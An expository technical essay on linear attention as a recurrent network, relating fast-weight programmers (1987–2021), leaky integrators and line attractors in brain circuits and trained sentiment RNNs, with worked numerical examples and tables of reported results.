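# Linear attention and fast-weight programmers as recurrent integrators

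## Background: integrators, line attractors and attention

Linear attention is a way for a language model to combine information from earlier tokens, the words and pieces of words that make up a text. A linear-attention layer works as a recurrent network. It carries a state of fixed size from token to token and updates it at every step, so the computation per token does not grow with the length of the text. The state is a matrix, and each token adds the outer product of two vectors to it. Fast-weight programmers, neural networks from the early 1990s in which one network rewrites the weights of another, use the same update.

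A state of fixed size cannot keep everything, and in most recent models its old contents fade as new tokens arrive, quickly in some directions of the state and very slowly in others. Slow directions also occur in brain circuits that hold a quantity, such as eye position, after the signal that set it has ended. Neuroscientists' standard model of these circuits is the line attractor, and researchers have since found approximate line attractors in recurrent networks trained on text. Whether the slow directions of a linear-attention state are comparable to those in line attractors depends on what the state retains, for how long, and in which directions.

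### Perfect and leaky integrators

A recurrent network computes its new state from its old state and the current input, with the same rule at every step. In the smallest example the state is a single number h, and the rule is

h_t = a h_(t-1) + x_t

where x_t is the input at step t and a is a fixed factor. Starting from zero and writing out the steps gives h_t = x_t + a x_(t-1) + a² x_(t-2) + ..., so an input that arrived k steps ago still contributes a^k times its original size.

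With a = 1, the network is a perfect integrator. Its state is the sum of all past inputs and stays constant when the inputs stop. With a between 0 and 1, the network is a leaky integrator, which also sums its inputs but loses a constant fraction of the total at each step. Under a constant input of 1, the perfect integrator's state grows without limit, while the leaky integrator's state levels off at 1/(1 − a), where the loss per step equals the input. With a above 1, any non-zero state grows even without input.

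The factor a is the eigenvalue of this one-number network. In a larger network with the linear rule h_t = W h_(t-1) + x_t, an eigenvector of the matrix W is a direction that W stretches or shrinks without turning, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. If W has a full set of eigenvectors, the network comes apart into separate one-number integrators, one for each direction, and each has its own a. These are the network's modes. (Eigenvalues can also be complex numbers, in which case the state rotates as it fades, and the size of the eigenvalue sets the speed of fading.)

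Two measures express an eigenvalue a as a length of time. The time constant τ is the number of steps in which a fading quantity falls to 1/e, or about 37 percent, of its initial value. Setting a^t equal to e^(−t/τ) gives τ = 1/|ln a|, which is roughly 1/(1 − a) when a is close to 1. The retention horizon is the number of steps in which the quantity falls to one thousandth of its initial value, or about 6.9 time constants.

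| Decay a | Time constant (steps) | Retention horizon (steps) | Level under a constant input of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 66 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 99.5 | 687 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 999.5 | 6,904 | 1,000 |

When the decay is close to 1, small changes in it have a large effect on the time constant. Raising the decay from 0.5 to 0.9 lengthens the time constant by eight steps, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 lengthens it by 900. Over a text of 1,000 tokens, a decay of 0.999 leaves 37 percent of the first input, and a decay of 0.99 leaves about 0.004 percent.

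### Line attractors

A single perfect integrator can rest at any value, but it has no other direction from which the state could return. A line attractor needs at least two dimensions: one in which the state can rest anywhere, and one in which it falls back. Kleinfeld (2022), in *Linear recurrent networks*, a set of lecture notes on neural circuits, builds such a network from two units that excite themselves and inhibit each other. For eigenvalues of 1 and 0.5, the update without input is

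h1 (new) = 0.75 h1 − 0.25 h2

h2 (new) = −0.25 h1 + 0.75 h2

Any state with h2 = −h1 is a resting state, meaning that the update reproduces it. From (2, −2), for instance, the first unit becomes 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 and the second −0.5 − 1.5 = −2. These resting states form a line through the origin. Adding 1 to both units of (2, −2) pushes the state off the line to (3, −1). The next states are (2.5, −1.5), (2.25, −1.75) and (2.125, −1.875), so the distance from the line halves at each step and the state converges to (2, −2). Adding (1, −1) to (2, −2) instead moves the state along the line to (3, −3), where it stays.

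Most inputs push the state both along the line and across it. An input of 1 to the first unit alone does so in equal parts. The push across the line fades within a few steps and the push along it remains, so the state settles at (2.5, −2.5). The network therefore integrates the difference between its two inputs and soon loses their sum.

Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, define a continuous attractor as a connected set of fixed points such that nearby states move towards the set and a disturbance within the set neither grows nor shrinks. When the set is a line, it is called a line attractor, and the direction along it is the neutral direction. Much of the neuroscience literature uses continuous time, where eigenvalues are rates of change and the neutral direction has eigenvalue 0. In a network that updates in discrete steps, the neutral eigenvalue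 is 1, because eigenvalues are the factors by which each step multiplies a disturbance.

The best-studied biological integrator is the brainstem circuit that holds the eyes in place. Eye movement commands are brief pulses, but the muscles need a steady signal to keep the eyes in their new position, so the circuit has to add up the pulses and hold the total. According to the review *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (2021), the circuit keeps its activity at many graded levels after the command ends, even in the dark, where the animal cannot use sight to correct its gaze. Kleinfeld notes that human eyes can stay still in the dark for about 20 seconds, nearly a hundred times the time constant of a single cell.

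Seung (1996), in *How the brain keeps the eyes still*, proposed that the persistent activity patterns of this circuit form an attracting line of fixed points. Each cell's activity leaks away, and positive feedback from the other cells is just enough to replace the loss. Drugs that weaken this feedback by blocking synapses turn the circuit into a leaky integrator with a shorter time constant, as the model predicts.

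The weakness of this mechanism is that the feedback must be tuned precisely. In the one-cell version, if activity leaks away with time constant τ0 and feedback of strength w restores part of it, the effective time constant is τ0/(1 − w). Lengthening the time constant from 100 milliseconds to 10 seconds requires w = 0.99, and at w = 1.01 the activity grows without limit. Koulakov, Raghavachari and colleagues (2002), in *Model for a robust neural integrator*, start from the same relation, in which the time constant of drift is that of the feedback divided by the error in tuning. They conclude that even the slowest known synapses would need strengths accurate to better than 1 percent. Shaham and Burak (2017), in *Slow diffusive dynamics in a chaotic balanced neural network*, analysed a network whose cells have a time constant of 10 milliseconds. In that network, a memory of several seconds requires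 a precision of about 0.1 percent.

Almost any change to the weights moves the eigenvalue away from exactly 1. If it falls slightly below 1, the line of resting states collapses to one point and the state drifts towards it. If it rises slightly above 1, the state drifts away from that point. At 1.01, a disturbance grows about 21,000-fold in 1,000 steps unless some nonlinearity stops it. The drift can be slow enough that the perturbed system still works as an approximate attractor for a while. Noise is a separate problem because nothing pulls the state back along the line. In simulations by Shaham and Burak, the irregular activity of the cells made the stored value wander at random, though less so in larger networks.

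An integrator can also work without fine tuning. Koulakov and colleagues replaced the graded units with units that switch on at one input level and off at a lower one, so that small errors in feedback do not change which units are on. Their simulated circuit held its values without drift when they raised or lowered the feedback strength by 8 percent. Such a network stores a value as the number of active units, and its robustness depends on a nonlinearity that a purely linear update does not have.

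### Finding slow directions in a trained network

Kleinfeld could choose his weights to have the eigenvalues he wanted. In a trained network, the weights are already set and the network performs its task, but nobody knows which states it rests in. The network is usually also nonlinear, so the eigenvalues of a single matrix can't identify those states.

Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, introduced the method that most later work uses. They define a quantity q, half the squared speed at which the state would move on its own, and search for states that make q small. A state with q = 0 is a fixed point, and one with a small but non-zero q is a slow point. They start the search many times from states that the network visited while performing its task, because those regions matter for the computation. Minimising q finds both stable fixed points and saddles, which attract the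 state from most directions and repel it along a few. Running the network until it stops would find only the stable fixed points.

Around each such point they linearise the network, replacing its rule with the best linear approximation nearby. The approximation's matrix, the Jacobian, describes how a small change in each unit affects each other unit, and its eigenvalues determine which disturbances fade, persist or grow. The approximation holds where the linear term is larger than both the leftover drift and the terms due to the true rule's curvature.

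In an example directly relevant to line attractors, Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 100 units to output the average of the last two input pulses, which arrived at random times. The task requires storing two numbers, and a designer might have used a plane of resting states, with one dimension for each number. Training produced something similar, a two-dimensional sheet of slow points. At each point, two eigenvalues were approximately neutral and the other 98 modes decayed fast. Only two points on the sheet were true fixed points. When the network ran for 1,000 seconds without input, its state drifted slowly along the sheet towards or away from them, but this drift hardly mattered during an ordinary trial, which lasted about 30 seconds.

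They then added random noise to the trained weights. The sheet stayed in roughly the same place, but the drift on it became faster and the output no longer held steady, though the mean squared error was still below 0.01 at the noise level they examined most closely. They argue that few realistic tasks require infinite memory, so a slow point can be an adequate solution, and that with noise a very slow point and a fixed point may be impossible to tell apart. This is why it makes sense to judge a trained network by how slow its modes are relative to the task, because requiring eigenvalues of exactly 1 would exclude nearly every trained network.

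### Sentiment classifiers that integrate evidence

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) applied the method to language in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*. They trained four kinds of recurrent network to read a review word by word and then classify it as positive or negative. One was a plain recurrent network. The other three, of which the LSTM and the GRU are the best known, had gates, which are learned factors that control how much of the old state is kept at each step. The training data were 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 film reviews from IMDB and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which contains 11,855 sentences from film reviews.

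Their main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews. Over 1,000 test reviews, two or three directions accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in its state, far fewer than it took before training. Neutral words barely moved the state. Words such as "amazing" pushed it one way and words such as "horrible" pushed it the other, and these effects added up. A search for points with very small q found about 500 along a curve. The curve's main direction lined up with the readout, the weights that turn the final state into a prediction. When the researchers set the network to a random state from its normal range and gave it no input, its movement died down within a few steps.

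At the points along the curve, the eigenvalues gave a time constant of about 1,000 tokens for the slowest mode and about 100 for the next two. The rest were faster. The average Yelp review is about 175 words long. By the formula above, a mode with a time constant of 1,000 keeps 84 percent of the first word's effect at the end of an average review, and one with a time constant of 100 keeps 17 percent. Only the slowest mode weighs the first and last words of a review nearly equally.

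A slow mode is useful only if the right inputs reach it, which Maheswaranathan and colleagues also checked. Each mode has a left eigenvector, which determines how much of an input enters the mode, and a right eigenvector, which is the direction in which the state then moves. For the slowest mode, positive and negative words had large projections of opposite sign on the left eigenvector, and neutral words had projections near zero. The right eigenvector pointed along the curve of slow points. The network was in effect keeping a running count of positive against negative words. The other architectures and datasets gave similar results, though the plain recurrent network sometimes learned a different solution.

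Two results limit how much the line attractor explains. First, the linear approximation was off by about 10 percent at each step, and these errors accumulated over a whole review, so it classified much less accurately than the LSTM. A linear model trained from scratch came within about 3 percent of the LSTM, so linear networks can do most of the task, and the failure came from the approximation. Second, the task requires little more than counting. A bag-of-words model, which adds up a fixed score for each word and ignores word order, reached 93.4 percent accuracy on Yelp, against 95.1 for the LSTM and 95.8 for the GRU, and it beat all four networks on IMDB.

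The missing two points on Yelp come largely from word order. In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) shuffled the words of each test review, and a GRU's accuracy dropped by about 4 percent, to near the bag-of-words level. They traced the effect to words such as "not" and "extremely", which push the state off the line. While the state is off the line, the network responds differently to the next words, so "bad" counts as less negative after "not". The state then returns to the line over 5 to 10 steps. Two directions captured 96 percent of these excursions, with mean time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 tokens, or retention horizons of about 18 and 30 tokens. Removing these directions from the state at every step disrupted the handling of context but left the counting intact.

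Errors die out along the fast directions of a line attractor, but these directions can also hold information. In this GRU they held the recent context, and their quick decay limited how many later words a "not" could affect. When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo added fading modifiers to the bag-of-words model, along with extra weight for the beginning and end of each review, its accuracy rose from 93.6 to 95.6 percent, which recovered about 90 percent of the GRU's advantage.

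### Three tests for a line attractor

The sentiment networks suggest three tests that also apply to networks built quite differently, including linear attention.

A mode is slow if its time constant is long relative to the span over which the task needs the information. A time constant of 1,000 tokens is long for a 175-word review, but in a 100,000-token document the same mode would lose information from the opening pages long before the end.

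A line or plane attractor requires a few slow directions among many fast ones. In the Yelp network, one mode decayed ten times more slowly than the next two, which were themselves clearly slower than the rest. If every direction of a state faded at the same slow rate, the state would have a long memory but no line or plane to settle on. A smooth spread of time constants from short to long is harder to judge, because the number of slow directions then depends on where one draws the boundary.

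In a linear network with a fixed matrix, the eigenvalues determine whether disturbances off the slow directions die away. A disturbance made up of directions whose eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in size eventually fades, although it may grow for a few steps first if the eigenvectors are not at right angles to each other. In a nonlinear network, or one whose update changes with each input, eigenvalues at a single point or step are weaker evidence. The direct test is to disturb the state and see whether the disturbance fades, as Maheswaranathan and colleagues did when they started their network from random states.

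A network could pass all three tests with a mode unrelated to its task, so the slow direction must also carry the quantity that the task needs. Evidence for this comes from which inputs reach the mode and how the readout uses it. This condition was easy to check for sentiment, because the task depends on one number. Predicting the next word of a text involves many quantities, most of which nobody has written down, so it is harder to tell what a slow mode in a language model carries.

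### Softmax attention

Most large language models do not rely on a fading state at all. They use softmax attention, the operation at the centre of the transformer architecture. For each token the layer computes three vectors: a query q, a key k and a value v. The output at token t is a weighted average of the values of all tokens so far,

o_t = Σ_i exp(q_t · k_i / √d) v_i / Σ_i exp(q_t · k_i / √d)

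where both sums run from i = 1 to t and d is the number of entries in a key. The product q_t · k_i measures how well the current query matches an earlier key. The exponential makes every weight positive and gives good matches much more weight than poor ones, the division makes the weights add up to 1, and √d keeps the products from growing with the size of the vectors.

Nothing in this equation decays with time. The layer keeps every key and value and recomputes the weights at each step, so the first token of a long text is as available as the latest one if its key matches the query. However, token t requires t comparisons, so a text of n tokens requires n(n + 1)/2, or about half a million for 1,000 tokens and 50 million for 10,000. The memory needed for keys and values also grows in proportion to the text's length. The exponential prevents a more efficient calculation because it depends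 on the query and key together, so the layer cannot sum over past tokens before it knows the query. Linear attention replaces the exponential with a form that lets the layer sum the past in advance into a single matrix.

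## Fast weights written by outer products, 1987 to 2016

The idea of summarizing the past in a matrix is older than softmax attention. It comes from research on fast weights, which are connection strengths that change while a network processes a sequence. The sentiment networks in the previous section had fixed weights after training and kept all temporary information in the activity of their units. Fast-weight networks store temporary information in their connections. According to *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025), a primer for neuroscientists, McCulloch and Pitts had already discussed changeable synapses in 1943, in one of the first papers on neural networks, but proposed replacing them with loops of fixed connections.

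### Two weights on every connection

In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut (1987) gave every connection a slow weight and a fast weight, whose sum was the connection's effective strength. Both weights learned from the same error gradient, the rate at which the network's error changes with the connection's strength. The fast weight took larger steps and shrank by 1 percent after every update, so it reflected only recent learning.

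Hinton and Plaut used fast weights to recover old knowledge temporarily. They trained a network with 10 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs on 100 random pairs of 10-bit patterns until it had learned them all. They then trained it on 5 new pairs, which damaged the old ones, and retrained it on only some of the old pairs. At first the other old pairs improved almost as much as the retrained ones, even when the retraining covered just 10 of the 100. Each pair depends on many weights, so retraining on a few pairs pushes all the weights back towards their earlier values. For a simpler network without hidden units, they calculated that retraining on half of the pairs would initially improve the other half 94 percent as much. The same recovery can happen without fast weights, but with them the repair fades, after which the new pairs are intact again.

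Each fast weight in this network is a leaky integrator with a decay of 0.99 per update. The weights were updated once after each sweep through the training pairs, so the time constant is about 100 sweeps. Each fast weight integrates error gradients, so it can store something only when a trainer supplies the correct answers. To use fast weights as a memory for a sequence, a network has to write to them at every step, without a trainer.

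### A network that writes another network's weights

In *Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links*, Schmidhuber (1991) added a second, slow network whose outputs are immediate changes to the weights of the fast network. The fast network produces the answer. Both networks are feedforward, meaning they contain no loops, and both can receive the current input. The journal article that followed, *Learning to Control Fast-Weight Memories* (1992), presents the design as an alternative to recurrent networks.

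Schmidhuber considered two ways of connecting the networks. The slow network can have one output for every fast weight, which becomes impractical when the fast network is large. Alternatively, it can produce two vectors, one with an entry for each sending unit of the fast network and one with an entry for each receiving unit. Each connection then changes by the product of its two entries. In today's terms the two vectors are a key k_t and a value v_t, and the changes form their outer product v_t k_t^T, the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th entry of the value times the j-th entry of the key. If the changes simply add up, the update is

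S_t = S_(t-1) + v_t k_t^T

and a fast network with a single linear layer turns its input q_t into the output S_t q_t.

For example, writing the value (2, 5) under the key (1, 0) into an empty fast-weight matrix puts 2 and 5 in its first column, and writing (3, 1) under the key (0, 1) puts 3 and 1 in its second. The query (1, 0) then returns the first column, (2, 5). The more the keys overlap, the more the stored values mix when read. If the second key had been (0.6, 0.8), the same query would have returned (3.8, 5.6), which is the first value plus 0.6 times the second.

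The transition matrix in this update is the identity, so every eigenvalue is 1 and each entry of the state perfectly integrates the products added to it. The state has no decaying directions, unlike a line attractor, in which every direction but one decays quickly.

Gradient descent trains only the slow network. The error at the fast network's output passes back to the fast weights and from there to all the earlier slow-network outputs that helped set them. Schmidhuber credits the general form of the weight update to Möller and Thrun, who published it in 1990. His own contribution was the exact gradient for inputs and targets that vary over time. One of his two algorithms tracks how every fast weight depends on every slow weight, so the computation per step grows with the number of fast weights times the number of slow weights. The other stores the history of activity and works backwards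 through it.

Irie and Gershman treat this training method as the decisive step because in earlier proposals, including Hinton and Plaut's, the networks did not learn how to change their fast weights. Irie is not a neutral historian, since he co-wrote *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021), which proved linear attention formally equivalent to the 1991 design. But the distinction is clear from the original papers.

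### What the first experiments tested

The 1992 article describes two experiments with unknown time delays, one on binding a value to a variable. Klaus Bergner, a student in Munich, carried out two experiments of this kind, and the 1991 paper gives the results.

In one experiment, the networks saw a random stream of the events A, B and C. The output had to switch on whenever B occurred for the first time since the last A, and stay off otherwise. Any number of steps could separate the relevant events. The task counted as solved when the error stayed within 0.05 for 100 steps in a row. The system solved it within 300 steps when the slow network had one output per fast weight, and in 800 steps when it used outer products.

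In the other experiment, the system had to remember where a driver had parked his car. The slow network occasionally received a signal indicating which of three parking spaces he had used, and three random inputs served as distraction. When the fast network's only input, "WHERE-IS-MY-CAR?", became active, that network had to indicate the right space. The system learned this within 6,000 steps, using one slow output per fast weight. The delays were short because the driver had a 25 percent chance of finishing his business at each step.

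The fast network had only three weights in both experiments. At that size, an outer product doesn't reduce the number of outputs needed from the slow network. In the first task, it requires four outputs, three for the key and one for the value, while the direct method requires three. The results show that gradient descent can train one network to operate another as a memory, but they provide little evidence about how much such a memory can hold.

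Nor did the experiments test perfect integration. At every step Schmidhuber passed each fast weight through an S-shaped function that kept it between 0 and 1:

w (new) = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 (w + Δw − 0.5)))

where Δw is the change from the slow network. Without further changes, a weight of 0.6 becomes 0.73, then 0.91, then 0.98, and comes to rest near 0.993. A weight below 0.5 falls to about 0.007 in the same way. Near these two resting values, a small disturbance shrinks about 14-fold per step. Such a weight is a latch that can hold one bit indefinitely but cannot hold a graded amount. It resembles a single switching unit in the circuit of Koulakov and colleagues, which needed many such units to hold a graded value.

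### More variables than units

Schmidhuber's reason for storing information in weights was that a network usually has many more weights than units. A fully connected recurrent network with n units has about n² weights, so if only the activities vary over time, training has to set about n² numbers to control n temporary variables. Schmidhuber (1993) aimed to improve this ratio in *Reducing the ratio between learning complexity and number of time-varying variables*, and Irie and Gershman describe that aim as part of the motivation for fast weights.

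A count for n = 100 shows that fast weights alone do not improve the ratio. In the table, the slow network has one layer and 100 inputs, and the fast network has 100 inputs and 100 outputs. The count for the recurrent network includes only the connections among its units.

| Design | Trained weights | Temporary variables | Trained weights per variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network with fixed weights | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
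| Fast weights, one slow output for each | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Fast weights, outer products | 20,000 | 10,000 | 2 |

If every fast weight has a separate output, the number of trained weights grows as fast as the number of fast weights. An outer product avoids this by changing 10,000 fast weights with only 200 outputs, but a single write cannot set those fast weights independently.

The number of variables also overstates how much can be read back. In *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past*, Ba, Hinton and colleagues (2016) note that a memory with N² weights that completes patterns of N numbers cannot be expected to store more than N patterns. Hopfield networks, an older type of memory that also uses outer products, store about 0.15N binary patterns, or 15 for N = 100. Better storage rules need repeated corrections, and Ba and colleagues preferred a rule that writes each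 pattern once and lets it fade.

### A matrix that fades and a state that settles

Their network is an ordinary recurrent network with a fast matrix added. After each step, the matrix shrinks by a constant factor λ and gains the outer product of the hidden state h_t, the vector of the hidden units' activities, with itself:

S_t = λ S_(t-1) + η h_t h_t^T

The number η is the write strength, and the hidden state serves as both key and value. Unlike Schmidhuber's slow network, this one has no separate outputs for writing. Training the slow weights still affects what the matrix stores, because it changes the hidden states.

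This is a leaky integrator of outer products whose transition is λ times the identity matrix. Ba and colleagues generally set λ = 0.95 and η = 0.5, which gives a time constant of 19.5 steps and a retention horizon of 135 steps. For the retrieval task below, they used λ = 0.9, which reduces these to 9.5 and 66 steps. The researchers chose these settings and used the same ones for every matrix entry and every input, so all directions fade at the same rate.

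Multiplying the matrix by a state h gives

S_t h = η Σ_τ λ^(t−τ) h_τ (h_τ · h)

with the sum running over all steps τ up to t. Each earlier hidden state comes back in proportion to its similarity to h and to how little it has faded. Ba and colleagues described this as a kind of attention to the recent past, and they used the sum in their simulations because it is cheaper than the full matrix when the sequence has fewer steps than the hidden state has entries.

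The matrix affects the next hidden state through an inner loop. The network first computes a preliminary state from its input and its previous state, using the slow weights. It then multiplies this state by the fast matrix, adds the slow weights' original contribution, applies the units' nonlinearity and repeats these steps for a set number of rounds. Each round pulls the state towards earlier states that resemble it. This feedback can become strong. If the same hidden state of length 1 occurred at every step, its outer product would build up to η/(1 − λ), or 10 times its original size at the general settings. Ba and colleagues kept the loop stable with layer normalisation, which rescales the summed inputs to the units in every round.

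The matrix fades linearly between inputs, with a known eigenvalue. While the matrix is held constant, the hidden state settles through a separate, nonlinear process. Settling is more like an attractor than fading is, because it draws the state towards particular patterns. These patterns are individual memories rather than a continuous line of resting states, and their pull weakens as the matrix fades. Additional rounds of settling gave similar performance on the retrieval task, so the network's success there did not depend on long settling.

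That task used strings such as "c9k8j3f1??c", for which the correct answer is 9, the digit after the first c. It had 100,000 training strings and 20,000 test strings. The comparison included a plain recurrent network, an LSTM and an associative LSTM, which has its own memory for linked items.

| Error rate on the retrieval task | 20 units | 50 units | 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent network | 62.11% | 60.23% | 0.34% |
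| LSTM | 60.81% | 1.85% | 0% |
| Associative LSTM | 60.13% | 1.62% | 0% |
| Fast weights | 1.81% | 0% | 0% |

The advantage of fast weights is very large at 20 units and almost gone at 100. This fits the argument about numbers of variables, since a network with 20 units also has a fast-weight matrix with 400 entries. Ba and colleagues call the problem a toy task that suits their method very well. The task also needs only a short memory. In the example string, the digit 9 arrives eight steps before the last matrix update that the final state can use, so its trace still has 43 percent of its original strength. The experiment does not show how well the method works when the answer lies several time constants back.

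The gains were smaller on images, which the networks received as a series of small patches. On handwritten digits, with 50 features, the error was 7.21 percent with fast weights and 12 percent with the LSTM. With 200 features, the error was 0.85 percent with fast weights and 1.10 percent with the LSTM. On facial expressions, accuracy was 86.3 percent with fast weights and 81.3 percent with the LSTM. A convolutional network, which processes all the patches at once, reached 88.2 percent.

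### Fast weights as synapses

Ba and colleagues also had a biological reason for their design. Working memory lasts from about 100 milliseconds to minutes, but the activity of a single cell fades in about 10 milliseconds, and lasting changes to synapses take minutes to hours. The eye-position circuit bridges this gap with finely tuned feedback between cells. Short-term changes in synapses can also bridge it. A synapse can temporarily strengthen because calcium is left over from earlier signals, or weaken because it has used up its transmitter.

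Irie and Gershman also propose, in what they call a speculative account, which parts of a synapse could carry out the outer-product update. In their simplest version, the firing rates of the sending cells serve as both key and query. The value is the calcium level in each receiving cell, which depends mainly on calcium entering through NMDA receptors. The fast weights are the strengths of the AMPA receptors, which carry most of the fast excitatory signal. Each synapse changes in proportion to the sender's firing rate times the receiver's calcium level, and this product is one entry of the outer product of value and key.

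Several findings make this plausible. AMPA synapses can change within seconds, and the change depends on calcium. NMDA receptors usually change more slowly, as the slow weights in such a scheme should. Synaptic changes also fade as proteins break down and diffuse away, which would correspond to the decay λ. However, the real calcium response is nonlinear, and the standard models leave out randomness and the time windows within which real synapses can change. Irie and Gershman's evidence also concerns how quickly synapses change, and includes no time constant for the fading to compare with the 19.5 steps of Ba and colleagues.

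The value can come from somewhere other than the receiving cell. In the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, some synapses change regardless of whether the receiving cell fires. Irie and Gershman suggest that at these synapses, cells in the hippocampal region CA3 supply the key and the query, while a signal from the nearby entorhinal cortex supplies the value.

The brain would have to read a value stored in synapses differently from one held by the eye-position circuit. The eye circuit's activity is itself the steady signal the muscles need. A fast-weight memory outputs S_t q_t, which is zero when there is no query, so a value stored this way would reach the muscles only while other cells kept supplying the right query.

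## Linear attention rewritten as a recurrent network, 2020 to 2021

Fast-weight networks were built by adding write rules to a memory. In *Transformers are RNNs*, Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020) derived the same outer-product update from the transformer by replacing one function in softmax attention and regrouping the resulting sum. A transformer layer could then run as a recurrent network with a state of fixed size.

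### From a weighted average to a running sum

Softmax attention weights each earlier value by exp(q_t · k_i / √d). Katharopoulos and colleagues put a general similarity function in its place:

o_t = Σ_i sim(q_t, k_i) v_i / Σ_i sim(q_t, k_i)

Both sums run from i = 1 to t. The similarity must not be negative, so that the output remains a weighted average.

They then choose a similarity that splits into one part for the query and one for the key. A feature map φ turns each vector into a list of numbers, its features, and the similarity is the dot product of the two lists:

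sim(q, k) = φ(q) · φ(k)

With this choice, each term in the upper sum is v_i (φ(k_i)^T φ(q_t)). Matrix products do not depend on how one groups the factors, so the term also equals (v_i φ(k_i)^T) φ(q_t). The query's features are now a common factor and move outside the sum:

o_t = [(Σ_i v_i φ(k_i)^T) φ(q_t)] / [(Σ_i φ(k_i)) · φ(q_t)]

Neither of the remaining sums contains the query, so the layer can keep both as running totals. Each new token adds one term to each. If q_t and k_t from here on stand for the vectors after the feature map, the layer becomes

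S_t = S_(t-1) + v_t k_t^T

z_t = z_(t-1) + k_t

o_t = S_t q_t / (z_t · q_t)

with S and z starting at zero. S_t is the state matrix, and z_t is the normaliser, which makes the weights add up to 1.

For a head with 64 features per key and 64 entries per value, S and z together hold 4,160 numbers, however long the text is. Softmax attention stores 128 numbers per token for the same head, so it needs more memory from the 33rd token on.

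The regrouping also allows the layer to be computed in either attention or recurrent form. During training the whole text is available, and the attention form can process all its tokens in parallel. During generation each token depends on the one before, and the recurrent form takes less computation. Irie and Gershman describe the compromise that most later models use for training, which splits the text into chunks, applies attention within each chunk, and passes a recurrent state from one chunk to the next.

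### Three tokens by hand

Suppose the values are single numbers and the feature map changes nothing. The state is then a row of two numbers. Three tokens arrive, and the first and third have the same key.

| Token | Key | Value | State S | Normaliser z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 5 | (2, 5) | (1, 1) |
| 3 | (1, 0) | 3 | (5, 5) | (2, 1) |

The query (1, 0) now returns the first entry of the state, 5, which is the sum of the two values written under that key. Dividing by the normaliser, z · q = 2, gives their average, 2.5. The query (0, 1) returns 5 with or without the normaliser, because the state holds only one value under that key.

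The first entry of the state (5, 5) is the sum of 2 and 3, but a single token with value 5 in place of those two would have produced the same state. Reordering the three tokens would not change the state either. Like bag-of-words models of sentiment, the sum ignores order unless the keys or values carry information about position. The latest value under the key (1, 0), which is 3, cannot be recovered from this memory.

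### The exact part and the approximate part

For a given feature map, the recurrent layer produces the same outputs as attention computed with the similarity function that the map defines, apart from rounding. Both differ from softmax attention, because no finite-dimensional feature map reproduces the exponential exactly.

Computing softmax attention's exp(q · k) exactly from separate features of q and k would take infinitely many features. In the series exp(x) = 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + ..., with x = q · k, the squared term contains every product of two entries of the key, which requires d² features for a key with d entries. The cubic term requires d³, and the series never ends. Sieber, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Differences in Foundation Models*, conclude that softmax attention is also a recurrent network, but with an infinitely large state.

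Stopping the series early still leaves many features to compute. For keys with d = 64 entries, the terms up to the square need 1 + 64 + 4,096 = 4,161 features. Katharopoulos and colleagues calculate that a squared similarity saves computation only when the text has more than d² tokens, or 4,096 here. Their sequences were shorter, so they used a simpler map that is not designed to approximate the softmax weights. It acts on each entry separately, turning x into x + 1 if x is positive and into e^x otherwise. The result is always above zero, which keeps the weights positive, and its slope is never zero, which helps training.

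The biggest loss is sharpness. Take two keys, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the query (1, 0). With the identity map, the normalised weights are 1/1.6 and 0.6/1.6, or 62.5 and 37.5 percent. Lengthening the query to (10, 0) multiplies both products by ten and leaves the weights unchanged. In softmax attention, the longer query gives the matching key 94 percent of the weight. Unlike this linear layer, a trained softmax layer can therefore suppress near-matches by producing longer queries or keys. Irie and Gershman note that without such a sharp retrieval function, a layer that stores every key and value is no more powerful than one that stores only their summed outer products.

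Sieber and colleagues found that linear attention approached the perfect accuracy of softmax attention as they increased the number of features in small models trained to recall values paired with keys. The sequences had 256 tokens with 16 pairs or 512 tokens with 64 pairs. Another approach uses random features that approximate the exponential on average. Irie and Gershman write that this works poorly in practice, but the evidence is mixed. Schlag and colleagues tested the Performer, a linear transformer with such features, on English-to-German translation. With 512 features it matched the ordinary transformer at 27.7 BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations. With 64 features it scored 24.4, below the 26.8 of the simple map of 2020.

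### Speed and quality in 2020

*Transformers are RNNs* reports speed-ups of up to 4,000 times in its abstract, but the figure depends heavily on which softmax model it is measured against. Katharopoulos and colleagues trained models to generate images pixel by pixel, using handwritten digits from MNIST and small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. Their main softmax baseline recomputed all keys and values for every new pixel. In an appendix, they added a softmax model that stored them, as language models normally do.

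| Generation speed | Softmax, recomputing | Softmax, storing keys and values | Linear attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits per second | 0.45 | 7.56 | 142.8 |
| Colour photographs per second | 0.004 | 0.32 | 17.85 |
| Seconds for a single colour photograph | 300.1 | 70.4 | 61.3 |

Linear attention generated 19 times as many digits and 56 times as many photographs per second as the stronger baseline. When generating one photograph at a time, it was only about 15 percent faster. Most of its advantage came from generating many images at once, which its small, constant memory use allowed. One graphics processor could generate 10,000 digits simultaneously.

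The linear model's quality relative to softmax attention varied with the task. On digits, it needed 0.644 bits per pixel to encode test images, against 0.621 for the softmax model (lower is better). On photographs the linear model did slightly better, with 3.40 against 3.47, but both models trained for one week, during which the linear model completed three times as many passes through the data. In speech recognition, its phoneme error rate was 8.08 percent, well above the 5.12 percent of softmax attention but below the 10.94 percent of an LSTM. Each training pass took 824 seconds for the linear model and 2,711 for the softmax model.

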